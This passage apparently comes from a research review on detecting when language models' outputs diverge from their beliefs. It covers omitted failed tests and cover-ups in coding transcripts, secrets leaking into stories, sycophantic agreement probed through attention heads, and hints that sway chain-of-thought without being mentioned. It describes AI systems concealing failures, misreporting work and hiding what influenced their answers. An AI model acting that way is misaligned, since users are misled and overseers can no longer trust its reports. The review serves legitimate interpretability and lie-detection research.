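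That count would matter a lot, because clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 innocent transcripts would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version of the model. Ordinary omissions, such as not reporting a missing file, are presumably much more common, but they may involve less planning and so leave weaker traces.

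A feature for a bad action can also be active when a model is deciding against it. In another transcript, an early version of the model was searching a computer's memory for passwords. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe code, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Anthropic suspects that such features represent both the idea of the action and the sense that it is wrong. If concealment features work this way, a detector based on them might flag an assistant that considered hiding a failed test but then reported the failure.

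### Secrets that leak into stories

Holding something back may also affect what a model writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. Another copy of the same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

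The secret words never appeared in the stories, but related themes often did. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. In a second version of the test, the writer had instructions to avoid any theme or image connected with the secret.

| Writer | Correct guesses, "don't reveal" | Correct guesses, "actively hide" |
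|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A guessing score far below 50% is as informative as one far above it. When Opus was told to hide the word "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. This story looks so unlike the secret that the guesser tends to pick the other one. Someone who always reversed the guesses on GPT-5.4's stories would be right 91% of the time, but they would need to know that the writer had been avoiding the word. Telling the guesser to look for suspicious gaps raised its accuracy clearly above chance for only two of the models, Opus and Grok.

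Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while guessers correctly matched the stories of a 70-billion-parameter version 84% of the time. Ashok and colleagues found the opposite when models hid their knowledge of a whole topic, since the larger models' stories revealed nothing about it. The results may differ because Holtzman and West gave a model one vivid word and had it invent a story from nothing, and their guesser usually had a specific word to look for.

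The main difficulty in using this leakage to detect strategic omission is that most of it shows only that the model was given the secret. When Holtzman and West gave models a word without asking them to keep it secret, four of the five models they tested this way leaked it almost every time. A theme in a story is therefore evidence that something was in the model's prompt, whether or not the model was concealing it. Only writing that avoids a subject is evidence of concealment itself.

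Leakage also depends on how much freedom the writer has. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models mostly told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was. Only one of five models clearly leaked the secret in five-paragraph essays. A list of 41 passing tests leaves even less room for choice than an essay, so its wording probably wouldn't reveal the failed test. A long account of the project might reveal it. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant that must not mention its company's shortage of cash but writes about "running out of money" in a report on something else.

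### Asking whether the answer was complete

An auditor can try to turn an omission into a lie by questioning the model afterwards, as Smith and colleagues suggested, instead of searching for traces of the omission itself. The auditor could ask, "Did your answer include everything the user would want to know?" An assistant that left out the failed test must then either admit that something is missing or say "yes". If it knows that the user would want to hear about the failure, "yes" is a lie that a mismatch detector can check.

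The contrast score that Hollinsworth and colleagues use would suit this case well, because the auditor writes both answers and the assistant can't dodge the question. But if the auditor asked only "Did you respond truthfully?", the assistant could sincerely answer "yes", since everything on its list was true.

The method works only if the assistant believes the user would want the missing fact. If the assistant concluded that the test was unreliable and not worth mentioning, "yes" is sincere and there is no lie to find. The detector also has to read a judgement about what the user wants, which may be hard, since Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes do worse when a model has to work something out.

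A broad question could also cause false alarms. Few answers include everything a user would want to know, so an honest assistant might regard "yes" as false too. "Did any test fail?" avoids this problem, but the auditor has to suspect a failed test before asking it. As a compromise, the auditor could ask whether the answer left out anything that would change the user's decision.

Most of the summaries in *JANUS* would pass either version, because they contained all the facts. Catching them would take a question about the overall impression, such as "Did you make the plan sound better than the facts justify?" Honest people could disagree about the answer, and a model might have no settled answer until someone asks.

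No one appears to have published a test of this method on answers that mislead only by omission. The closest evidence is Hollinsworth and colleagues' work on censored Chinese models, where a follow-up question worked very well. But that question was about truthfulness, and they excluded most of the evasive and half-true answers that a test of omission would need.

A good experiment would keep the reply the same and change what the user knows and asks. In the first conversation, the user has already seen the failed test and asks only for the names of the others. In the second, the user asks how the whole run went. The assistant gives the same list of 41 tests both times, and the auditor then asks whether it left out anything the user would want to know. A detector that responds to misleading omission should flag the answer "no" in the second conversation but not in the first. If it flags both,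 it may only be detecting that a test failed.

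## Sycophantic agreement

If a test has failed and the user remarks "so it all works," an assistant that agrees says something false, unlike one that only leaves out the failed test. The assistant that agrees may or may not believe what it says.

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in a model's answer caused by the user stating a belief, not as agreement itself. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. But the user's opinion can change the answer in several ways, and only one of them creates a mismatch between the model's belief and its output.

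### Three ways to agree with a wrong user

Suppose someone asks three models whether the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973 or 1974. All three correctly say 1973. In a new conversation, the user adds "I think it was 1974", and all three say 1974. Here are some invented figures for how likely each model considers 1973 to be:

| What happens | Belief in 1973 without the remark | Belief in 1973 with it | Answer | Mismatch |
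|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps its view | 90% | 88% | 1974 | Yes |
| The model changes its view | 90% | 25% | 1974 | No |
| The model had no settled view | 52% | 47% | 1974 | No |

The first model's answer is a knowing falsehood, because the model assigns it an 88% chance of being wrong. The second model is sincerely mistaken. The third was almost guessing both times, and the remark was enough to change its answer. A perfect mismatch detector would flag only the first, although all three users receive the same wrong answer.

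Changing one's view can be reasonable. Bayes' rule says how far a remark should move a belief:

$$\frac{P(1974 \mid \text{remark})}{P(1973 \mid \text{remark})} = \frac{P(1974)}{P(1973)} \times \frac{P(\text{remark} \mid 1974)}{P(\text{remark} \mid 1973)}.$$

The second model's odds on 1974 went from 9 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour, a 27-fold increase. That increase is justified only if the user was 27 times as likely to say "1974" when it was right as when it was wrong. This might be true of someone reading the date off a plaque, but not of someone who just thinks it was 1974.

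Researchers can partly screen out cases where the model had no settled view. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses only facts that a model judges correctly, because a model that agrees with a false claim about something it doesn't know may just be ignorant. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "Uncertain", and counts changes from uncertain to wrong separately from changes from right to wrong. But neither method can show whether a model that knew the answer beforehand changed its view or kept it when it agreed with the false claim.

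### Opinions and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses simple arithmetic to separate agreement from praise. If a user correctly states that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. Praise, such as "a truly insightful question", can accompany a right or wrong answer.

A model's praise may be only politeness. A possible mismatch between what the model says and what it believes is easier to identify when the praise includes a judgement that researchers can check. If a model tells a student that an essay is excellent but rates the same essay 3 out of 10 when a stranger submits it, that is some evidence that it didn't believe the praise.

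Opinions are harder to check because no fact settles them. If a model agrees that modern art is the greatest form of art, it contradicts itself only if it has a different view. A model that usually gives a balanced answer may have no view at all.

### Attention heads that follow the user's doubt

A language model's layers contain *attention heads*, components that move information from one token to another. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of sycophancy in these heads and elsewhere in two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the models factual questions and replied to the answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 21% of questions, kept its right answer on 31%, and corrected a wrong answer on 11%.

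Linear probes distinguished cases where the model sycophantically changed its answer from cases where it kept its answer, with up to 99.6% accuracy when they read a whole layer of Gemma. Only a few individual attention heads, in the middle layers, carried a strong signal. However, the examples appear to include the model's second reply, so the probes may partly have detected phrases such as "My apologies".

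The heads also affected the models' answers. When Genadi and colleagues shifted the activations of the most informative heads away from sycophancy, the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Shifting them in random directions gave 45.1% and 42.7%, respectively. These heads attended most to the user's disagreement and to the model's own words giving in to the user.

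The evidence that the model still believed the right answer is weak. It had given that answer one turn earlier, which suggests it believed it then, but it could have changed its view when the user objected. Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier research. The two pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine of −0.22. Pushing activations along the truthful direction made answers more accurate but didn't make the model switch less often. The probes therefore seem to detect an internal trace of giving way to the user, which need not involve disbelief.

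### Leaning towards the user, sentence by sentence

Researchers can watch agreement develop in models that write a chain of thought. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user spends several turns describing personal stakes or doubts, then asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. One user, whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami, asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation, when the right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes.

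At the end of each sentence of the reasoning, Duszenko measured how likely the model was to complete "the answer is" with each option, and calculated

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right answer})}{P(\text{user's answer})}.$$

In the tsunami conversation, the model at first favoured the right answer. Then it mentioned the village and wrote that it was "leaning towards tidal waves and sedimentation", and the score fell from 5.4 to −2.4. If the scores are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to 1 for the right answer to 11 to 1 against. A small neural network reading the activations at the end of each sentence explained between 48% and 74% of the variation in this score, depending on the model. A linear probe explained at most 46%.

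Duszenko also identified the sentences that committed a model to the user's answer. To find them, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence was a "sycophantic anchor" if including it made correct final answers much rarer. Linear probes distinguished these anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer, with balanced accuracy of 74–85%.

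Because anchors used the word "user" about ten times as often as other sentences, Duszenko checked whether a classifier given only the words could do as well. This comparison used a looser definition, which counted a sentence as an anchor if it changed the share of correct answers by at least 20 percentage points.

| Model | Activations | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
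| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Llama was the only model in which probes on activations did much better than the words alone. In Falcon, the probes did worse than the words. Duszenko suspects that Falcon stores the signal in components the probes did not read, but did not test this.

Duszenko used only questions that a model answered correctly in at least six of ten neutral attempts. That is better evidence of knowledge than a single right answer, but a model that is right six times out of ten may not have a settled view. Duszenko suggests that the trace comes from sycophantic models actively suppressing what they know, but this remains a hypothesis.

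If anything, the scores are evidence that the models changed their view, because the odds shifted towards the user's answer before the final reply. But the scores measure what a model is about to say, which can differ from what it believes. A model that has written that it is leaning towards an answer will probably give that answer regardless of what it believes.

### Giving way on facts and on opinions

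In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether models represent sycophancy about facts in the same way as sycophancy about opinions. They had GPT-5-mini write 3,000 opening exchanges about facts and 3,000 about opinions. In the factual exchanges, a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion exchanges, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant disagrees or takes a neutral position. The user then objects with a phrase such as "No, that's not true", and Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B writes the next reply.

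Another model labelled the replies, and a human agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample. Baez and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each conversation, with these AUROCs:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

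When the probes were applied to the other type of sycophancy, their scores fell by only 0.06–0.07 in Gemma but by 0.22–0.30 in Llama. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, gave a similar result. The factual and opinion directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, and in Llama each direction had much less effect on the other type.

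Much of the signal may come from wording. A classifier given only the replies had an AUROC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Gemma's replies can be easy to classify from wording alone, as in "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies. I am malfunctioning".

The factual probe also works well when Gemma gives in to the user on matters of opinion, such as whether museums have turned art history into marketing. These cases have no settled fact to disbelieve, so the good transfer makes it less likely that the probe detects disbelief. The probe could still be detecting insincerity in general, but only if Gemma has opinions of its own and is overriding them.

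This experiment provides no evidence that the models retained the right answer. GPT-5-mini wrote the original corrections, and the design doesn't show that Gemma or Llama would have made them. A model might have good reason to doubt a correction that is attributed to it but that it wouldn't have written.

### Whether the right answer survives

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. To see what happened to the right answer, the researchers then used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final processing step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

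Llama-3.1-8B develops a preference for the right answer in its middle and later layers when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion, but when the opinion is included, it "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". This looks more like a belief that never formed than one the model overrode, despite the paper's title.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that the logit lens reveals only answers in a form ready for output. They instead copied activations from conversations without a user opinion into conversations with one and checked whether the right answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt at around layer 12, and the model retrieved an answer only from layer 17 onwards. The heads that normally retrieve the right answer retrieved the user's answer instead.

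Disabling a small number of attention heads that carried the user's opinion removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. This suggests the model could still have retrieved the correct answer when it agreed with the user, but it doesn't show that the model represented the user's answer as false while giving it.

The results were different when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer. A largely different set of heads was involved, and several of them strongly encoded the model's original right answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. This is closer to a model that keeps its view and says otherwise, but the original answer was still in the conversation, so the heads may have encoded what the model had said rather than what it still believed.

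In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models detect the user's mistake even when they agree with it. Across twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, Pandey compared activations when the user's opinion was wrong with activations when it was right. The heads that differed most were largely the same ones that distinguish true statements from false ones. When Pandey disabled these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%).

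This is good evidence that the heads help models resist users who are wrong. It is much weaker evidence that models notice a mistake when they agree with it, because Pandey sorted the prompts by whether the user was right, not by whether the model agreed. Gemma-2-2B resisted 72% of the time, so those cases could account for most of the signal. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with wrong users only 3.5% of the time. To support the title's claim, the signal would have to appear in the cases where the models agreed with a wrong user.

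Pandey also found that agreement on contested opinions involved heads in many of the same positions, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the factual one. The factual signal therefore doesn't seem to mark agreement in general. It may be a better starting point for a mismatch detector than a probe trained to recognise capitulation.

### Pleasing the user or learning from them

If a model keeps its view and agrees only to please the user, it should agree less when the user can't see its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this on two Claude and two GPT models. The models were always told that only accuracy counted, and were told either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong opinion shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases.

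The models also followed wrong claims from sources other than the user. They followed apparently credible sources, such as experts, more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, the models that switched mostly chose the source's answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that revising answers in response to new information is useful, and that factual sycophancy largely results from giving the user's word too much weight in that process.

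That is more consistent with a model changing its view than keeping it. But the model could also agree automatically, regardless of who is watching, and might still believe the right answer. Some of the models may also have had no settled view, since a single correct answer was enough for a question to qualify and the researchers chose wrong answers that another model found plausible.

In the older and smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested, agreement barely changed whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, but it was 13.6 percentage points higher on average for "I believe" than for "they believe". These models seem to have responded more to the wording of the remark than to its value as evidence.

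Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models. When they zeroed out 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, out of billions, the models became less sycophantic but also less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. Training a model to disregard users could have the same side effect. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also accepted fewer justified corrections (27% compared with 98%).

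### Whether sycophancy is deception

Sycophancy can arise without anyone planning to mislead. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and developers use these preferences to train models. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), sycophancy can emerge from the overall pattern of the preference data even if no single example teaches it.

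Sycophantic agreement is behavioural rather than strategic deception under the broad definition that Shi and colleagues use. Philosophers who think deception requires intent would want evidence that the model meant to mislead, and a habit of agreeing doesn't provide it.

How a model learned a habit and how easily developers can correct it don't settle whether the habit is deceptive. Some people also want to keep sycophancy separate from deception because a sycophantic model need not know whether its developers are watching, and because, as Smith and colleagues noted, developers can train such habits away. But a child may learn through reward that saying "I've brushed my teeth" gets him to bed without a fuss, and he is still lying if he knows he hasn't brushed them.

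The case for calling sycophancy deception would be stronger if a model worked out what each user believed and repeated it back to win approval. It would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user, even if training had rewarded this. The private-grader experiment found little evidence of this behavior, but it covered only multiple-choice questions with factual answers.

It is also unclear what false belief sycophantic agreement creates. The user already thought the Opera House opened in 1974, so agreement mainly adds the belief that the model thinks so too. Chisholm and Feehan consider this kind of belief central to lying. A model could therefore deceive a user by agreeing about modern art if it had a different opinion. If it has no opinion, its agreement may be closer to what Frankfurt calls bullshit.

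## Motivated reasoning

When the coding assistant dismisses its failed test as a network fluke, each step of its reasoning may be sensible, since networks do fail. The problem is that its training rewarded finished jobs, which may have led it to look for an excuse instead of running the test again.

### Wanting a conclusion and justifying it

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. When the opposing arguments are strong, people often have to accept conclusions they dislike.

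On this account, the wish influences which memories and rules come to mind when a person looks for reasons, and the person then draws a conclusion that follows from them. People keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't realise that they are using only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

Kunda defines a motive as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of reasoning. It is unclear whether a language model has wishes, but most of the account still applies if "motive" means anything that tilts the answer without being evidence for it, such as a reward in training or a role assigned by the prompt. A model with such a motive should favour some considerations over others, resist the tilt when it can't build a plausible case, and write reasoning that looks impartial. We don't know whether it would also be unaware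 of the tilt. This matters for lie detection because a model that can't tell what tilted its answer has nothing to conceal.

In the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning in people pointed out that those who seem to believe what they want may just be drawing the conclusion that their earlier beliefs made most plausible. For example, a student with good marks has reason to expect more good marks. The same objection applies to models, since a model that changes its answer after reading an expert's opinion may be treating that opinion as evidence. Some agreement with users can be explained the same way.

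### The planted hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. The hint can be a professor's opinion, a formatting tag that marks an option as correct, or black squares beside the right options in worked examples. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

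*Lie to Me* (2026) tested six types of hint on 12 reasoning models and found that the hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers on average, depending on the model.

Models often leave the hint out of their reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. But they argue that this omission may only mean that the reasoning is incomplete, since a short text can't list every influence on an answer. To test this, they sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. With the other two hints, extra samples made little difference.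 Incompleteness may therefore explain some of the omissions, though this is little help to a user, who normally sees only one response.

### Many small nudges

An unmentioned hint could change the answer directly, with the written reasoning playing no part, or it could bias the reasoning itself, as Kunda's account would suggest. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of biased reasoning in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They collected 40 chains of thought that followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. Then they pasted the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

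As Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the reasoning, the model reached the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence causing most of it. The model could no longer see the hint, and the individual steps were plausible enough that it did not immediately backtrack. They call this "nudged reasoning". They also found that the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

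Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes numerically. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt $x$ and a chain of thought $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with a hint. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change from leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote with it. Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. If adding only the hint raises this to 40%, and swapping only the reasoning raises it to 50%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40.

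With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for the formatting tag, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. The written reasoning therefore often helps produce the answer, which makes it more likely that the model believes the answer by the time it gives it.

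### The answer and the reasons for it

Two mismatches are easy to confuse. In an *answer mismatch*, the model gives an answer that it believes is false. In a *reason mismatch*, the model gives reasons that did not produce its answer. Suppose a model would normally answer C, but the prompt says that the answer key marks D.

| What the model does | Answer mismatch | Reason mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Still believes C, answers D and argues for D on the evidence | Yes | Yes |
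| Reasons its way to believing D because of the key, then argues for D on the evidence | No | Yes |
| Still believes C, answers D and says it is following the key | Yes | No |

A belief–output mismatch detector can catch answer mismatches, but it can catch a reason mismatch only if the model asserts something about its reasons. If the model argues only that D fits the evidence, it asserts nothing about why it chose D, so leaving out the key is an omission. As with other omissions, an auditor can get an assertion by asking, "Would you have given the same answer without the key?" Answering "yes" is false if the key changed the answer.

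But "yes" is a lie only if the model represents what caused its answer. A model could represent that the key lists D and that its own answer is D without representing that the key caused its answer. "Yes" would then be a sincere mistake, and the detector would be right not to flag it.

### Probes before and after the reasoning

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with questions from four datasets covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. For each question, they hinted at every option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a formatting tag that marked the option as correct, or an earlier reply in which the model appeared to have chosen that option.

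They sorted the responses by comparing them with the model's answer without a hint:

- *Motivated:* the model switched to the hinted option.
- *Aligned:* the model chose the hinted option both times.
- *Resistant:* the model kept its own answer, which differed from the hint.

The earlier reply produced the most motivated responses, and the formatting tag produced the fewest. Models were least easily swayed on algebra and most easily swayed on common-sense questions. This suggests that, like Kunda's subjects, they are more easily swayed toward a conclusion when it is easier to argue for.

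The probes were nonlinear and read the activations either just before the model began reasoning or at the end of its reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared them with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and rated how likely the hint was to have decided the answer. For the expert and formatting hints, they excluded any reasoning that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

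| Probe reads | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | Motivated or aligned | About as good as the monitor |
| After the reasoning | Motivated or aligned | Better than the monitor, though only slightly for Llama |
| Before the reasoning | Motivated or anything else | AUROC of 0.65–0.82 |

The probes that read activations from before the reasoning began did about as well as a monitor that read all of the reasoning. Such probes could save computation by letting a system stop a biased chain of thought before the model writes it. However, the monitor was a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

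Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint favoured. In Qwen and Gemma, the probes were right more than 86% of the time at the end of the reasoning, even though the reasoning had not mentioned the hint. In one test on Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The model may return to the hint as it nears an answer. But accuracy was also high when the model had not followed the hint, so the probes detected which option the hint favoured, not whether the hint had influenced the answer.

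### What these probes may recognise

Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their main probes rely on. The probes may rely on whether the hinted option is correct, because the design ties this closely to the labels. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without a hint. Hinting at each option in turn gives 100 aligned responses, where the hint matches the model's own answer, and 80 of these are correct. If the model follows half of the 300 hints that contradict its own answer, that gives 150 motivated responses, of which only 10 are correct. A detector that only recognised correct answers would have an AUROC of about 0.87.

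A probe applied after the reasoning would have found an answer mismatch if it detected that the model believed its own answer was wrong. But the probe could also succeed by detecting that the model was unsure about the question or tends to defer to experts, and neither means that the model disbelieves its answer. The labels can't show which of these the probe detected because they record only that the answer changed. A model persuaded by the hint gets the same label as one that privately kept its view.

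Before the model starts reasoning, it has not asserted anything, so there can't be a mismatch. At that point the probe predicts what the model will do. If following a hint counts as motivated reasoning, the signal is an internal trace of it, but the experiment doesn't show that the signal is a trace of disbelief.

The labels also depend on a single answer to each version of the prompt, and models sometimes change their answers at random. Hopkins and colleagues found that many apparent cases of sycophancy in their data were probably random variation, since adding a user's opinion also moved answers away from that opinion.

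### The answer-key test

Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced this randomness by asking each question ten times without a hint and keeping it only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a line with the option that the answer key marked as correct. A case was honest if that option was the model's usual answer, and deceptive if it was a different option and the model chose it. In both cases, they kept only replies that did not mention the key.

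The researchers removed the written reasoning, asked the model, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and calculated the contrast score. On Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe almost perfectly distinguished the deceptive cases from the honest ones. The self-report baseline, which needs no probe, did the same on most of the larger models.

The larger models often wrote in their reasoning that they were following the key. On a question about how the Upper Palaeolithic differed from the Middle Palaeolithic, Qwen3.5-397B chose greater variety in stone tools all ten times. When the key instead marked a shift from stone to materials such as bone and wood as correct, the model wrote that its usual answer was "a very strong candidate for the 'real' archaeological answer". It then argued for the key's option without mentioning the key. The probe gave "yes" a higher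 suspicion score after this reply than after any of the 197 honest replies.

This model seems to have known what influenced it, and probably still believed its original answer. It didn't always hide the influence, though. In its first three attempts at the same prompt, it had mentioned the key in its visible reply, so the researchers discarded those attempts.

The test provides more evidence about reason mismatches than about answer mismatches. Ten identical neutral answers establish what the model believed before it saw the key, but an answer key is strong evidence, so the model could have trusted it and sincerely changed its mind. It would still be wrong to say that it would have given the same answer without the key. The high scores are therefore compatible with either an answer mismatch or a change of mind.

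The probe may also have responded to something simpler. The key's option was usually wrong in the deceptive cases and right in the honest ones, so a probe that treated "Yes." as an endorsement of the earlier answer could do well without detecting the key's influence.

### Concealment or confabulation

Hopkins and colleagues raised a different possibility, that a model may be *confabulating*, or inventing a plausible reason without access to the real one. They were trying to explain why their lie detectors transferred poorly between kinds of lie. In one of their settings, worked examples taught models that a star marks the right answer. A model then chose a starred wrong answer, "a graph", to a question about recording data on fish. When asked why, it answered that a graph was the best tool for comparing measurements. The process that chose the answer used the star, but the process that explained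 it may have used only the question. If the two processes don't share information, the model isn't concealing the real reason.

They did not test this by examining the model's internals. They note that it fits their finding that models were better at spotting lies when asked about another AI's conversation than when asked about their own. But a model that was staying in character or protecting its earlier answer might show the same pattern.

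*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) produced similar explanations by inserting hints into models' reasoning. When asked to justify their choices, the models gave reasons unrelated to the hints, such as "focusing on diversity of fields" when selecting scientists. The paper describes this as concealing the hint's influence, but a model that didn't know about the influence could have given the same reasons.

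Written reasoning counts against confabulation in many cases. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 responses in which 12 reasoning models had chosen a hinted wrong answer. Searching for words related to the hint gave these results:

| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
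| Neither | 11.8% |

In most of these cases, the model had apparently noticed the hint. But Young's search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear for other reasons in thousands of words of reasoning. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint.

Even a clear mention of the hint doesn't show that the model knew it had changed its answer. In the answer-key test, the Nemotron and Kimi models mentioned the key in their reasoning in 98–100% of the deceptive cases, but also in 60–74% of the honest ones, where the key hadn't changed the answer. Reasoning like the Palaeolithic example, where the model identifies its own preferred answer and then sets it aside, is better evidence.

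Confabulation remains plausible when the influence is diffuse or the model writes no reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) edited prompts to look for the causes of unexpected behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread the range in only one of 30 attempts.

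They then asked another model to predict, from a transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe activations didn't improve its predictions. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Models may be influenced by a feature without representing it as a cause, or the tools may fail to find that representation. In either case, a lie detector would have trouble detecting that the feature caused the behaviour.

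### Observations that would decide between them

The answer-key test shows that large models can often tell, when asked, that the key changed their answer, but not that they knew this when they wrote their explanation. A model could reread the question, notice that it would normally choose C, and infer that the key must have made it choose D. It would then be reaching that conclusion only after being asked, much as the models in Shkolnikov's experiment seemed to make up a secret choice only when asked about it.

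*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to tell these possibilities apart. It distinguishes between a model that uses the original text to work out what it would have said and one that consults its earlier internal state. Researchers can test for this by altering the earlier state while leaving the text unchanged. If altering the activations from when the model chose D changes its later explanation of that choice, the explanation depends on a record of the choice. If the explanation stays the same, the model is probably inferring its reasons from the text, as an outsider would.

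It would also help to compare the model with a different model that reads the same transcript. If the second model can tell just as well whether the key mattered, there is no evidence that the first has special knowledge of its own reasons. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even at saying whether removing a hint would change their answer. But the models may have learned which hints generally sway models, and the researchers don't claim that the skill involves introspection.

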